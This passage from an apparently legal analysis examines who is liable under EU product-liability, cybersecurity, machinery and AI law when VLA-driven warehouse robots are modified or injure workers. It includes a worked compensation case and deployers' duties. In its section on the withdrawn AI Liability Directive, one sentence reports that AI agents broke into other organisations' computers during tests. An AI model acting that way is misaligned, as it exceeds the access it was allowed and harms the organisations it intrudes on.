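| Deployer installs a new ROS 2 release | Integrator, but nobody for the new release | Integrator, perhaps also the deployer (?) | Integrator | Robot maker, or the hospital if the change affects the AI's compliance (?) |
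| Integrator sends out a new VLA version | Integrator | Integrator | Integrator | Robot maker |
| Deployer fine-tunes the VLA on its own goods | Integrator, but nobody for the new weights | Integrator, perhaps also the deployer (?) | Integrator, or the deployer if the robot needs new protection (?) | Robot maker if it foresaw the training, otherwise probably the hospital (?) |
| Robot keeps learning in use | Integrator | Integrator | Integrator (?) | Robot maker (?) |

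#### A ROS 2 security patch

The patch does not change anyone's role. The maintainers who wrote it have not modified the robot, and they give their software away. The deployer only installs what the integrator sent. Even if the deployer downloaded the patch directly from the ROS project, installing it would normally reduce the risk and so would not be a substantial modification.

The integrator still has to check the timing. If the monitor's stop signal travelled through ROS 2 and the patch added a security check that delayed it by 0.1 seconds, a person and the arm would come 31 centimetres closer before the arm began to brake, at the walking and arm speeds assumed earlier. If the integrator had to add protection because of this, the patch could be a substantial modification of the machine. The integrator would remain the manufacturer but would have to repeat the affected part of its assessment.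 The patch would not delay the stop signal if the monitor had its own wiring.

#### A new ROS 2 release

The deployer's engineers might install the faster navigation software from a new ROS 2 release without asking the integrator. Under the Machinery Regulation, the integrator remains the manufacturer as long as the monitor still protects people and the robot needs no further protection.

The CRA leaves a gap here because nobody has a manufacturer's duties for the new release running on this robot. The deployer does not become a manufacturer, however insecure the release is, because it uses the robot itself and does not supply it to anyone. The integrator has to handle vulnerabilities in the software it supplied, but that software no longer runs on this robot. If the deployer later sells the robot second-hand as part of its business, it becomes the manufacturer of at least the part it changed,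 provided the change was substantial.

It is less clear who the manufacturer is if the deployer pays a robotics firm to do the upgrade. The firm may have supplied a modified product when it handed the robot back, or it may only have provided a service. The draft guidance doesn't settle this, because the manufacturer is whoever carries out a substantial modification "or has the modification carried out", which could mean either the firm or the deployer.

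#### The integrator's new VLA version

The integrator made the change, so it remains the manufacturer under every law, even if the new weights come from an open-source publisher. The publisher only released a model and did not modify the robot.

According to DataGuidance, the PLD treats a product as newly supplied when a software update substantially modifies it. A robot sold in 2025 would normally stay under the 1985 liability rules. But if the integrator updates it in 2029 with a VLA that also lets it hand parcels to people, the revised PLD probably applies from then on, and the ten-year period for claims starts again. An update that only makes the robot pick the same parcels more reliably would probably not change which rules apply or restart the period.

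For robots sold before 11 December 2027, the date also matters under the CRA. Under the draft guidance, manufacturers should be able to show an authority that their later updates were not substantial. An integrator that kept no record of what each VLA version changed could hardly do so.

#### The deployer's own fine-tuning

The deployer records 50 hours of its staff guiding the arm to handle wine bottles, and continues training the VLA on the recordings. Under the CRA, the result is the same as with the ROS 2 release, whether or not weights count as software, because the definition covers any change to the product. Under the Machinery Regulation, the result depends on whether handling bottles makes new protection necessary.

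The PLD is harder to apply. If the integrator supplied a fine-tuning tool and invited customers to use it, it consented to the change and remains responsible. If the deployer replaced the weights on its own initiative, the change was outside the integrator's control. The deployer then becomes a manufacturer only if the change is substantial and the deployer puts the robot into service.

That last condition may be impossible to meet. The PLD defines "putting into service" as the first use of a product not previously placed on the market, and the integrator had already placed this robot on the market. On a literal reading, a deployer that changes its own robot and keeps it never becomes a manufacturer. But the recital that DataGuidance paraphrases treats a substantially modified product as supplied or put into service anew. A court would probably follow the recital, since the words "puts it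 into service" in Article 8(2) would otherwise have almost no effect.

If the fine-tuning is not substantial, the deployer is not a manufacturer. The integrator could argue that the defect arose only after the sale, because of a change it never approved. The worker might then be unable to claim from anyone under the PLD, unless the robot was already defective when the integrator sold it.

Fine-tuning is also unlikely to make the deployer the provider of a new general-purpose model. Under the Commission's guidelines on such models, the fine-tuning would normally have to use more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The VLA in the earlier calculation took about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP to train. On the same assumptions, 50 hours of recordings contain 360 million tokens, and ten passes through them take 6 × 3 billion × 3.6 billion, or about 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is half a percent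 of the original.

A different kind of change could make the AI Act apply after all. If the deployer adapts the robot's camera software to rate how fast each worker clears the belt, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25(1)(c), because the exemption for machinery does not cover rating workers.

#### A robot that keeps learning

A robot can also change without anyone installing new software. If it adjusts its own weights after each failed grip, after a year it moves differently from the robot the integrator sold. The PLD fairly clearly makes the integrator responsible for these changes. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective, and according to a recital, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

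Under the Machinery Regulation, the integrator must assess how the robot's behaviour is intended to evolve before selling it, so learning within the assessed limits is a change it foresaw. Article 43(4) of the AI Act has a similar rule for changes that the provider determined in advance and documented. The position is less clear when learning goes beyond the limits. Both laws refer to a person who makes the modification, and a deployer does not make one merely by using the robot. It might make one if its staff deliberately taught the robot a new task, such as lifting sacks, or switched off the limits.

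Continued learning also makes it hard to tell when a change happened. If a robot adjusts its weights 10,000 times in a year, the adjustments may be substantial together but not individually. The integrator could store the weights every week and run the same tests on each copy. It could then show when the behaviour changed and return the robot to an earlier state.

### Does the rule discourage repairs and improvements?

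A warehouse company that retrains a clumsy robot, rather than leaving it alone and remaining a customer, may have to assess the whole machine, declare that it complies and compensate people the robot injures. The objection to this rule is that it punishes the people who know the robot's daily faults best and makes the freedom to change open-source software much less valuable once the software is inside a machine. The Cybersecurity Coalition raised a related concern that routine fixes could bring disproportionate burdens under the CRA.

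The definitions exclude most repairs. Under recital 42 of the CRA, maintenance and repair are not necessarily substantial modifications if purpose, functions and risk stay the same, and the PLD's recitals exempt repairers who make no substantial modification. A deployer that adds a second laser scanner to improve protection changes the safety control system, but the change is not substantial if the scanner creates no new hazard. When a modification is substantial, Euronorm's *The new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* says that restarting the CE process "doesn't have to be a major ordeal". Under the draft CRA guidance, modifiers need not repeat tests for anything they did not affect.

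The stronger reply is that someone must be responsible for the changed robot. A worker with a broken wrist should not lose a claim because two companies each blame the other's version of the model. The integrator has never seen the 50 hours of recordings and cannot test what the VLA learned from them. If the integrator were liable for every customer's training, it would probably encrypt the weights and lock the computer, and deployers could then change nothing.

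This reply justifies making the deployer responsible, but it doesn't justify leaving the deployer unsure whether it is responsible. A company with ten robots cannot read the integrator's risk assessment, and the definitions are uncertain enough that its lawyer may advise against any change. The integrator could remove much of the uncertainty by telling customers which changes it has foreseen. For example, it might allow fine-tuning on parcels up to 10 kilograms if the robot then completes 10,000 test picks without a dangerous movement, which takes five days at 2,000 picks a day. No law requires the integrator to publish such a list, and it has a reason not to, because it remains responsible for every change it allows.

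## Who pays when an open-source component causes an injury

When the warehouse robot breaks a worker's wrist, the worker can claim full compensation from the integrator under the PLD without finding out whose code was at fault. This applies even if the error is in a volunteer's package or in weights that another company trained. Whether the integrator can recover part of the money depends on who supplied the faulty component and on what terms.

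### What the worker can claim, and from whom

Article 6 covers all financial losses that follow from an injury, such as treatment costs and lost wages. It covers pain and suffering only as far as national law does. The worker can also claim for private belongings, such as a smartwatch that the arm crushed. Januschewsky (2026) points out in *Neue Produkthaftung* that, under the new rules, injured people no longer have to bear the first €500 of property damage themselves. If an accident insurer has already paid for the worker's operation, national law may transfer that part of the claim to the insurer.

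Under Article 8, the integrator's liability for the robot extends to any component that it built in or allowed someone else to build in. If the manufacturer of a defective component is also liable, the two are *jointly and severally liable*, so the worker can demand the full sum from either but collect it only once.

If the robot's manufacturer is outside the EU, the worker can also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If neither exists in the EU, the firm that stores and ships the robot can be liable. A dealer is liable only if no liable firm in the EU can be identified and the dealer fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the worker's request.

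These rules help less against a foreign model publisher. When an integrator downloads weights directly from a company in the United States, there may be no importer, and the worker might have to enforce a judgment abroad. Suing the integrator is therefore easier.

The publisher's licence does not protect it from the worker, because Article 15 makes exclusions of liability ineffective against an injured person.

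### Why the volunteer does not pay

Suppose the planner's collision check misses the worker's forearm. The PLD does not apply to the volunteer's planner. According to recital 15, the integrator can be liable for damage the faulty software causes, but the volunteer cannot, because the volunteer never placed a product on the market.

The German government wanted the law itself to exempt makers of open-source components from liability. Its February 2026 bill, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, does this in the same section that makes other component manufacturers liable.

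The integrator cannot recover the money from the volunteer under the PLD either, because Article 14 allows recourse only against others who are liable under the directive. It therefore bears the full cost of the volunteer's bug. This is defensible because the integrator chose the planner, could test it in the robot and can include the cost of insurance in the robot's price, while the volunteer charges nothing for the planner.

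A company that sells supported versions of free packages, as Canonical does, would normally be liable to the worker alongside the integrator if it supplied the faulty planner commercially. A paid support contract can therefore give the integrator another company to share the compensation with, as well as security updates.

The PLD does not change national negligence rules, so the worker could still sue the volunteer for careless programming. The worker would have to prove the carelessness without the help that the PLD gives claimants, and would have little reason to try unless the integrator was insolvent. Article 8(5) allows Member States to use or set up compensation schemes for that situation, but does not require them to.

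### What makes a robot defective

When a court asks whether a robot is as safe as people are entitled to expect, the expectations of "the public at large" count, as the European Union specifies in recital 30. The integrator's engineers therefore do not set the standard. Article 7 lists circumstances that a court must consider, and several are important for a robot that runs a VLA:

- Foreseeable use includes foreseeable carelessness. Recital 31 mentions machine users who lose concentration, so the integrator cannot assume that workers always look before they enter an aisle. A warning in the manual does not make an unsafe robot safe.
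- Safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements matter too. A robot that obeys anyone on the warehouse network may be defective for that reason.
- Besides the robot's ability to keep learning, the court must consider the foreseeable effect of products used with it, such as the conveyor belt.
- If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, its failure to do so counts against it. This applies to the monitor that should stop the arm.

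A court normally judges the robot as of the date of sale, but if the integrator keeps control of it after that, for example because it can send updates, the court looks at the moment when that control ends. A robot sold in 2029 that still receives updates in 2033 may therefore have to meet the expectations of 2033. The release of a better robot or a newer VLA does not in itself make the old one defective.

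Under recital 30, a court may treat a product as defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective, so one finding can affect a whole fleet. The recital is aimed at products such as life-sustaining medical devices, but 800 robots with identical model weights resemble a production series more closely than most goods do, and a lawyer for the next injured worker would certainly make that argument.

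### Getting hold of the evidence

Most of the evidence about the accident is on the integrator's computers. Under Article 9, a worker who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the integrator to disclose relevant evidence. For the warehouse robot, the evidence could include the monitor's log, the recorded camera images, the version of the VLA and the results of the integrator's tests.

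The integrator may have to compile new documents, such as a list of every software version the robot has run. The court can also require the integrator to present technical data in an understandable form. Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for instance by excluding the public from a hearing. The court might therefore let an expert run the model under supervision without giving the worker's lawyer a copy of the weights.

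Article 9's disclosure rules apply only between claimants and defendants. If the injured worker sues only the integrator, national procedural law determines whether the deployer has to hand over any video of the accident or records of earlier near misses.

The worker has three years to start proceedings, counted from when they knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and who is liable. But the Machinery Regulation only requires data on safety decisions to remain available for a year, so if the worker waits 18 months, the integrator may have lawfully deleted the log.

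### When the court presumes a defect

Article 10 makes it easier for the worker to prove the defect and the causal link by creating presumptions that the integrator can rebut.

| What the worker has to show | What the court then presumes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The integrator failed to disclose relevant evidence | A defect | It refuses to hand over the monitor's log |
| The robot breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect | The robot lacks a log that the law requires |
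| An obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use | A defect | The arm swings across an aisle where there is no parcel |
| The robot is defective, and such a defect typically causes this kind of damage | The causal link | A wrongly moving arm breaks a wrist |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both | Nobody can explain why the VLA chose the movement |

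The last presumption matters most for AI. Recital 48 names machine learning as an example of complex technology, and the worker does not have to explain how the VLA works or why that makes proof difficult. National courts often require a high degree of probability, but in such cases the worker only has to show that a defect is likely.

The presumption does not reverse the burden of proof. A worker who can prove only that a robot was nearby when their wrist broke has not shown that a defect is likely. The integrator may also argue that proof is not excessively difficult, for example because its logs record exactly what happened.

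### The integrator's defences

An integrator can avoid liability by proving one of the defences in Article 11, though some rarely apply. For example, it could show that it never placed the robot on the market, perhaps because a thief took a prototype from its laboratory. It could also show that a legal requirement caused the defect, but complying with a safety standard is not enough.

Under Article 11(2), a manufacturer cannot avoid liability by arguing that a defect probably arose after the sale if the defect comes from software, missing safety updates or a substantial modification, provided that these were within the manufacturer's control. If an arm starts to overreach after the integrator sends out a new VLA version, the integrator cannot argue that the robot was safe when it left the factory.

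The integrator can sometimes still use the defence when a customer ignores an update. For example, attackers might learn in 2031 to break an encryption method that was secure when the robot was sold in 2029. The integrator offers an update, the deployer does not install it, and an intruder injures a worker. The defect arguably arose after the sale, and under recital 51 the integrator is not liable for a missing update if installing it was beyond the integrator's control. The defence would fail if the planner already contained the exploited flaw at the time of the sale. In either case, the intruder's part in the accident does not reduce the integrator's liability.

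The remaining important defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect given the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge". The integrator must prove this, and what its own engineers knew is irrelevant. A published study describing the problem counts against the integrator even if nobody at the company had read it.

Article 11(2) does not remove this defence for software under the integrator's control, but updates make it harder to use. Suppose a robot sold in 2029 injures someone in September 2030 because its VLA misjudged a shelf with reflective edges, a flaw researchers had shown in VLAs that February. Article 11 refers to knowledge at the time of the sale "or" while the product was under the manufacturer's control, so the integrator might argue that the state of knowledge in 2029 is enough. Recital 52 mentions only the period of control. The German government's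 bill clearly used the later date where the manufacturer keeps control, so an integrator that could have sent an update would be responsible for flaws researchers found after the sale.

### When the model publisher is liable too

A model publisher shares liability only if it supplied the weights commercially, the weights count as a product, and a defect in them made the robot defective. It is doubtful that a weights file counts as a product without the program that runs it.

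Even then, the publisher has a defence that the integrator lacks. The publisher is not liable if the defect is attributable to the robot's design or to the integrator's instructions. For example, if the integrator mounted the camera where the gripper hides the shelf, the publisher can attribute the defect to the camera's position.

The publisher can also argue that the defect probably arose after it released the weights, because the integrator fine-tuned them. However, the definition of the manufacturer's control covers changes to which the manufacturer consents, and an open licence expressly allows everyone to modify the weights. On a literal reading, every modified copy would remain under the publisher's control, and the publisher could not use this defence for defects in it. A court would probably reject that reading, because it would make publishers with open licences liable for defects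 introduced by thousands of strangers, while publishers who forbid modification would keep the defence.

An integrator that has compensated the worker can claim part of the money back from a liable publisher under Article 14. National law determines the shares. Under section 15 of the German bill, they depend on the circumstances, especially on who mainly caused the damage. The presumptions in Article 10 are designed for people who claim compensation for their own damage, so the integrator may have to prove without them that defective weights caused the injury.

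Under Article 12(2), the integrator has no right of recourse against a software maker if it waived that right by contract and the software maker was a micro or small enterprise when it placed the component on the market. A small enterprise has fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. Partner and linked companies count towards these limits, so a ten-person laboratory that belongs to a large corporation does not qualify.

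The rule protects small software makers less than the European Parliament originally wanted. According to the Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive*, a summary of the negotiations, its members proposed exempting these makers from liability altogether if another firm would be liable for the damage. Under the final version, the worker can still demand the full sum from a publisher with eight employees, which would then have to recover it from the integrator.

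Open licences usually state that the authors accept no liability, but it is unclear whether this counts as a waiver of recourse. A small publisher that earns money from its weights would be safer with an explicit agreement. For larger publishers, national law determines whether such a clause is valid.

### A broken wrist

Suppose the integrator first supplied a guarded robot in January 2029. A large company supplied the VLA commercially, and the integrator fine-tuned it. The robot's monitor finds blind corners on a map of the warehouse and slows the arm near them.

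In September 2030, the deployer moves a row of shelves, which creates a new blind corner, but does not have the map renewed as the instructions require. Two days later, the VLA misestimates the depth of a shelf and sends the arm 40 centimetres past it into the aisle. A worker comes round the corner 60 centimetres from the arm. The monitor triggers a stop, but at full speed the robot needs at least 1.02 metres to stop, and the arm breaks the worker's wrist.

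The worker's losses come to €60,000:

- €9,600 for treatment and rehabilitation
- €30,000 in lost earnings over ten months
- €20,000 for pain and suffering, which national law allows in this example
- €400 for a private smartwatch

#### Proof

The worker sues only the integrator. A photograph, a medical report and a colleague's statement make the claim plausible, so the court orders the integrator to disclose its logs and the recorded camera images. The robot's VLA chooses its movements partly at random, so an expert runs it on the images 1,000 times. The arm reaches too far in 37 runs.

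The worker may not need this test. An arm that reaches past a shelf into an aisle in ordinary use has probably malfunctioned in an obvious way, and the court would then presume a defect. If the court disagrees, the worker can argue that explaining a VLA's decision is excessively difficult and that the test makes a defect likely. Fractures are a typical result of a blow from a robot arm, so the court also presumes that the defect caused the injury.

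#### The integrator's answers

The integrator argues that the accident would not have happened if the deployer had updated the map. This does not help it against the worker, because under Article 13 a third party's fault does not reduce the compensation. The integrator may also have to explain why the robot relied on an outdated map, since warehouses often move shelves and a robot that compared the map with its own scanner data could have slowed down.

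The integrator then argues that the worker was looking at a phone. An injured person's own fault can reduce the compensation, so if the court put the worker's share of the fault at 10%, the worker would receive €54,000. In this example, the court treats walking round a corner without looking up as an ordinary lapse and awards the full amount.

Finally, the integrator argues that nobody could have known about this particular misjudgement. The court is unlikely to accept this, because tests by Fei and colleagues had already shown in 2025 that modest changes in a scene can make VLAs fail.

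#### The split

The integrator pays €60,000 and tries to recover it from the model publisher. To show that its fine-tuning did not cause the error, it runs the publisher's original weights on the same images. This test works only if the original model can control this type of arm. The original model reaches too far in 31 of 1,000 runs, compared with 37 for the fine-tuned model. The difference is small enough to be chance, so the tendency was probably there before the fine-tuning.

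Suppose the national court considers the integrator 50% responsible, the publisher 20% and the deployer 30%. The deployer is not liable under the PLD, because it neither made nor supplied the robot, and moving shelves does not count as modifying the robot. Article 14 therefore does not apply to the deployer, and national law determines whether it must contribute to the compensation. Some countries protect employers from claims over accidents at work.

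| Situation | Integrator bears | Publisher bears | Deployer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large commercial publisher | €30,000 | €12,000 | €18,000 |
| Small commercial publisher, recourse waived | €42,000 | €0 | €18,000 |
| University that supplied the weights non-commercially | €42,000 | €0 | €18,000 |
| The same university, and national law shields the employer | €60,000 | €0 | €0 |

The last three rows assume that the integrator must cover every share it cannot recover. The worker receives €60,000 in every row, provided the integrator is solvent or insured.

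### The same movement, but only damaged goods

Now suppose the aisle is empty and the arm hits a rack of electronics. The deployer loses goods worth €38,000, a rack worth €7,000 and €15,000 from two days of interrupted work. The total is again €60,000, but the deployer cannot claim any of it under the PLD, which does not compensate companies or cover property used only for professional purposes. The PLD also excludes damage to the robot itself and the loss of business data, such as the warehouse's stock records.

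The deployer has to rely on its sales contract with the integrator. If the contract limits liability to €25,000, and national law allows this, the deployer bears the other €35,000. It could also sue the model publisher or the volunteer for negligence, but it would have to prove carelessness, and courts in many countries are reluctant to award compensation for purely financial losses, such as the interrupted work.

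The result depends on who owns the damaged goods. If a parcel contained a violin that its private owner had sent for repair, the owner could claim its value from the integrator under the PLD. A self-employed courier could also claim if the arm dented a van that the courier used both for work and privately.

### Can a statistical error be a defect?

Integrators and model publishers may object that a wrong reach by a VLA is not a defect. Every trained model makes some errors, and one that errs in 31 of 1,000 attempts at a difficult scene may perform as well as such models can. The robot that hurt the worker is no different from others of its type. The PLD does not require absolute safety, and a robot is not defective merely because a better one exists.

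Under recital 46 of the PLD, courts should presume that a glass bottle is defective if it explodes in ordinary use, although such explosions are very rare and bottle makers cannot prevent every hairline crack. The comparison with the worker's robot is imperfect, because a cracked bottle differs from what its maker intended, while the robot's VLA computed its movement exactly as its weights determine. But defectiveness under the PLD depends on the safety that the public may expect, and the maker's design is only one circumstance among many. Under recital 32, people may legitimately expect software and its algorithms to be designed to prevent hazardous behaviour.

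The objection is weaker for an integrator that knows the error rate. If its VLA is known to sometimes reach too far, the integrator has to build a robot in which such an error does not hurt anyone. The worker can then argue, without discussing the VLA, that the robot was defective because nothing stopped the arm in time.

The defence about scientific knowledge is unlikely to help either. In 1995, Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided a case about an exploding mineral water bottle under the old product liability rules. It held that the defence does not cover a danger the maker knows about but cannot detect in the individual bottle. By analogy, an integrator that knows VLAs misjudge distances could not defend itself by arguing that a particular misjudgement was impossible to predict.

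The objection is much stronger for the model publisher. Suppose it supplied a general model, published the model's error rates and stated that robot makers must not rely on it to keep people safe. The public can hardly expect such a model to protect anyone by itself, so the model may not be defective even though the robot containing it is. The worker would still receive compensation, but the integrator could not recover the publisher's €12,000.

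The hardest cases concern robots with very good protection. Performance level d allows less than one dangerous hardware failure per million hours, so 10,000 robots each working 4,000 hours a year could meet the standard and still have almost 40 such failures between them annually. A worker injured because a circuit broke could rely on the comparison with the bottle. The claim is less certain if the injury happened because a carefully tested learned detector failed to recognise the worker, an error it made once in several million hours. A court might decide that the public does not expect a detector to do better.

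An integrator might add that its robots injure fewer people than human warehouse staff do. Article 7 requires courts to consider all circumstances, so they could take this comparison into account even though the article does not list it. The argument would be weak if an affordable safeguard could have prevented the injury. Only a court can settle the point, and the first cases under the new rules will take years to reach the higher courts. Member States must then publish the final judgments of their appeal courts, and the European Commission will collect them in a public database.

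### National laws at the deadline

Member States have until December to write the directive into national law. *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Faegre Drinker, listed only Hungary as finished on 24 June and reported no significant progress in 13 of the 27 Member States, including France, Poland and Spain. Some may have caught up since.

Germany will meet the deadline. According to Januschewsky, its parliament passed the new law on 8 October, and the government published it in the official gazette on 27 October. Austria's consultation on its draft ended on 12 November, but its government had not submitted a bill to parliament by 4 December.

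If a country is late in transposing the directive, its old product liability law stays in force until it does. Courts must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as its wording allows, but an injured worker cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company. Someone who loses a claim for this reason may be able to sue the state. The Austrian draft covers products supplied after 8 December, so if parliament keeps that date and passes the law next spring, it will also apply to robots that integrators sold in the months between. Januschewsky advises companies to act as if the new rules already applied.

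The directive is meant to make the rules the same everywhere, and Article 3 forbids Member States to be stricter or more lenient unless it allows an exception. The drafts that Faegre Drinker compared nevertheless differ on points that could decide the worker's claim:

- **Finland** does not include the defence about scientific knowledge, as was already the case under its old law. An integrator whose robot injures someone there could not argue that the defect was impossible to discover. Article 18 allows countries to keep such existing rules. Germany's draft retained the defence for everything except genetically engineered products.
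- **Finland and Sweden** dropped the word "excessive" from the presumption for complex cases, so a worker there might only have to show that proof is difficult. Article 18 does not cover this change. An integrator could argue that it conflicts with Article 3, and the EU's Court of Justice might have to decide.

Faegre Drinker warns that such differences could lead claimants to choose the country with the most favourable law. A warehouse worker will usually have little choice, since the accident, the worker's home and the sale of the robot are normally all in one country. The differences matter more to an integrator that sells the same robot in 15 countries and needs insurance that covers every country.

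### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive alongside the new PLD. The AI directive was for fault-based claims under national law, for example against a company that used an AI system carelessly. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, would have presumed that a defendant's fault caused the AI system's harmful output. Businesses could have benefited too, so the proposal might have helped the deployer with the crushed electronics.

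The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). The withdrawal matters less for a worker who can sue the integrator under the PLD than for someone who can sue only a deployer and must still prove fault and causation under national rules that differ between countries.

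The debate resumed this autumn, after AI agents broke into other organisations' computers during tests. In a European Parliament debate in October, Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules, while the centre-right's Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act was enough. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a law that also covers the testing and development of AI. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, has also said that the AI Act is enough.

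Van Sparrentak's proposal would also affect robot makers. If an unsold prototype injures a visitor in the integrator's test hall, it is doubtful whether the PLD applies, because the integrator has not supplied the robot to anyone. The visitor's claim would depend on whether a test counts as the robot's first use "in the course of a commercial activity". If it does not, the visitor has to sue under national law, which in many countries means proving that the integrator was careless.

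## What the organisation using the robot must do

A company that uses a robot as the integrator delivered it has duties under workplace safety law, which covers nearly every employer, and for some robots under Article 26 of the AI Act. The CRA and the PLD impose no duties on such a company, so the deployer that moved its shelves without updating the robot's map broke neither.

The CRA's duties fall on the firms that make, import or sell digital products. Clifford Chance's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) notes that Member States may add cybersecurity requirements for buying or using products for specific purposes, such as defence. A military depot could therefore face rules about its robots that a parcel company would not.

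The CRA entitles the deployer to information. Springlex's *Annex II Information and Instructions to the User* (2024) lists what must come with the robot, including a contact point for reporting vulnerabilities and instructions for installing security updates. The deployer may ignore all of this, but if it skips an update and the robot then injures someone, the integrator may escape liability under the PLD. The injured person would then have to rely on national rules about the deployer's liability.

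### What Article 26 requires

People who use an AI system in a personal non-professional activity are not deployers, according to the AI Act's definition on the website of the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers of high-risk systems must:

- use the system according to its instructions
- assign human oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support
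- ensure that any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative
- monitor the system, and if using it as instructed may endanger people, stop using it and inform the provider or distributor and the authority
- report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider, then to the importer or distributor and the authorities
- keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months
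- inform workers' representatives and affected workers before using the system at the workplace.

A supervisor who needs a manager's permission to stop the machine probably lacks the authority that Article 26 requires. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short compared with the three-year limit for claims under the Product Liability Directive. A deployer that breaches Article 26 risks the same AI Act fines as a provider.

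According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 26* page, these duties start together with the other high-risk rules, in December 2027 for software that rates workers and in August 2028 for AI in products. The Commission must publish guidelines on Article 26.

### Which robot deployers it reaches

Since the July amendment, a warehouse that uses the learned-stop robot has no duties under Article 26 for the robot's person detector. The AI Act therefore does not require the warehouse to tell the integrator when the detector fails to detect someone.

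The same warehouse comes under Article 26 if its robots also monitor or evaluate workers. The European Commission's draft guidelines on Annex III treat monitoring and evaluating as alternatives, so either is enough. Applied to a warehouse, their examples suggest the following:

| What the software does | Probably high-risk? |
|---|---|
| Counts each worker's parcels per hour for the supervisor | Yes |
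| Gives the best shifts to the fastest pickers | Yes |
| Sends the nearest worker with a forklift permit to a blocked robot | No |
| Tells only the worker that a parcel is on the wrong belt | No |
| Tracks people solely to keep the arm away from them | No |

The exception in the last row depends on the word "solely". If the robot records who steps into its path and a manager later uses the recordings in a staff appraisal, the warehouse can no longer rely on the exception for safety monitoring. Splitting the work between two programs does not help. If the robot exports picking times and a separate scheduling tool ranks workers by them, the draft guidelines treat the combination as one system where it materially influences decisions about individuals.

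Hospitals that use high-risk AI in surgical robots must follow Article 26 from August 2028. The exemption for models already on sale by then covers hospitals because it applies to "operators", a term that includes deployers. However, systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030. It is uncertain whether every public hospital counts as a public authority.

Article 4 requires deployers to support their staff's "AI literacy" even when their AI is not high-risk, although since July they need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge. Oddly, a literal reading of the machinery rules means that Article 4 covers the guarded robot, whose VLA is probably not high-risk, but not the learned-stop robot's detector if that detector is high-risk.

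Article 2(11) of the AI Act, in the amended text from Osborne Clarke, allows national rules and collective agreements that protect workers better than the Act does when employers use AI. In Germany, a works council, which employees elect to represent them, has a say before the employer introduces technical equipment intended to monitor employees' conduct or performance. German courts also apply this rule to equipment that is merely capable of such monitoring, so it probably covers a robot whose cameras record identifiable workers.

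### What employers owe their workers

Two EU directives apply to the warehouse through national law, whether or not its robot contains AI. Directive 89/391 makes employers responsible for workers' safety in every aspect of their work. Directive 2009/104 adds rules for work equipment, which includes robots.

**Risk assessment.** The employer must assess the risks in writing, including those from its choice of equipment, and adapt its measures when circumstances change. It must also consult workers or their representatives about new technology. The employer remains responsible even if it hires an outside safety expert. A CE mark is not enough, because the equipment must also suit the particular workplace. Under these rules, the warehouse should have checked the new blind corner when it moved its shelves, even if the robot's manual had never mentioned maps.

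**Inspection.** If a robot's safety depends on how it is installed, a competent person must inspect it before first use and again after assembly at a new site. The robot also needs periodic inspections if working conditions could make it deteriorate dangerously, and further inspections after exceptional events such as accidents, modifications or long periods out of use.

The legislators wrote these rules for equipment that wears out, and the directive does not mention software. But a new VLA version can change every movement the arm makes, so it is sensible to treat it as modification work. It is more useful for an inspector to measure whether the monitor still stops the arm within the calculated distance than to watch a few dozen picks, which would reveal little.

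Employers must train workers when they start, when they change jobs and when the employer introduces new equipment or technology. The training must be free to workers and take place during working hours. Employers must also tell workers about dangers from equipment near them, even if they do not use it, which includes workers who only walk through the robot's aisle.

**Maintenance.** The employer must keep the robot at the required level of safety throughout its working life. If a missing security patch lets a stranger move the arm, the employer can hardly argue it has maintained the robot properly. Employers in Germany can follow TRBS 1115 Part 1, a technical rule on protecting safety-relevant control equipment against cyberattacks.

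Each country's own rules, not these duties, determine who pays compensation after an accident. In 2007, the EU's Court of Justice rejected the European Commission's argument that Directive 89/391 requires employers to be liable regardless of fault.

### Compensation in Germany and France

German law generally makes people liable only if they are at fault. Under section 823 of the Civil Code, an injured person must show that the robot's user carelessly breached a duty to keep others safe. Some people, such as keepers of motor vehicles, can be liable without fault, but no such exception covers robots in general.

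In France, Article 1242 of the Civil Code makes people liable for damage caused by things in their keeping. The keeper is whoever has the use, direction and control of the thing, normally its owner. If a moving robot arm hits a visitor, the keeper is liable even if it was careful, unless it has a defence such as *force majeure*, an event it could neither foresee nor prevent.

| Injured person | Germany | France |
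|---|---|---|
| Warehouse worker | Statutory accident insurance pays for treatment and most lost wages, but not for pain and suffering. The employer is liable only if it acted intentionally. | Social security pays fixed benefits. The worker receives more, including for pain and suffering, if the employer's fault was "inexcusable". |
| Visitor to the warehouse | The visitor must prove carelessness. | The company is liable as keeper. |
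| Hospital patient | The law presumes an error if the hospital could fully control the risk. | A public hospital is liable for failed equipment without fault, a private one normally only for fault. |
| Neighbour's child in a household | The child's family must prove carelessness. | The household is liable as keeper. |

In France, an employer commits an inexcusable fault if it knew or should have known of the danger and did not take the necessary measures. If the injured worker or a staff representative had already reported the risk, the law treats the fault as established. An email saying "the arm came over the shelf again" could greatly increase what the warehouse has to pay. In Germany, the same email would not give the worker a claim against the employer, but the accident insurer can demand its money back from an employer that was grossly negligent.

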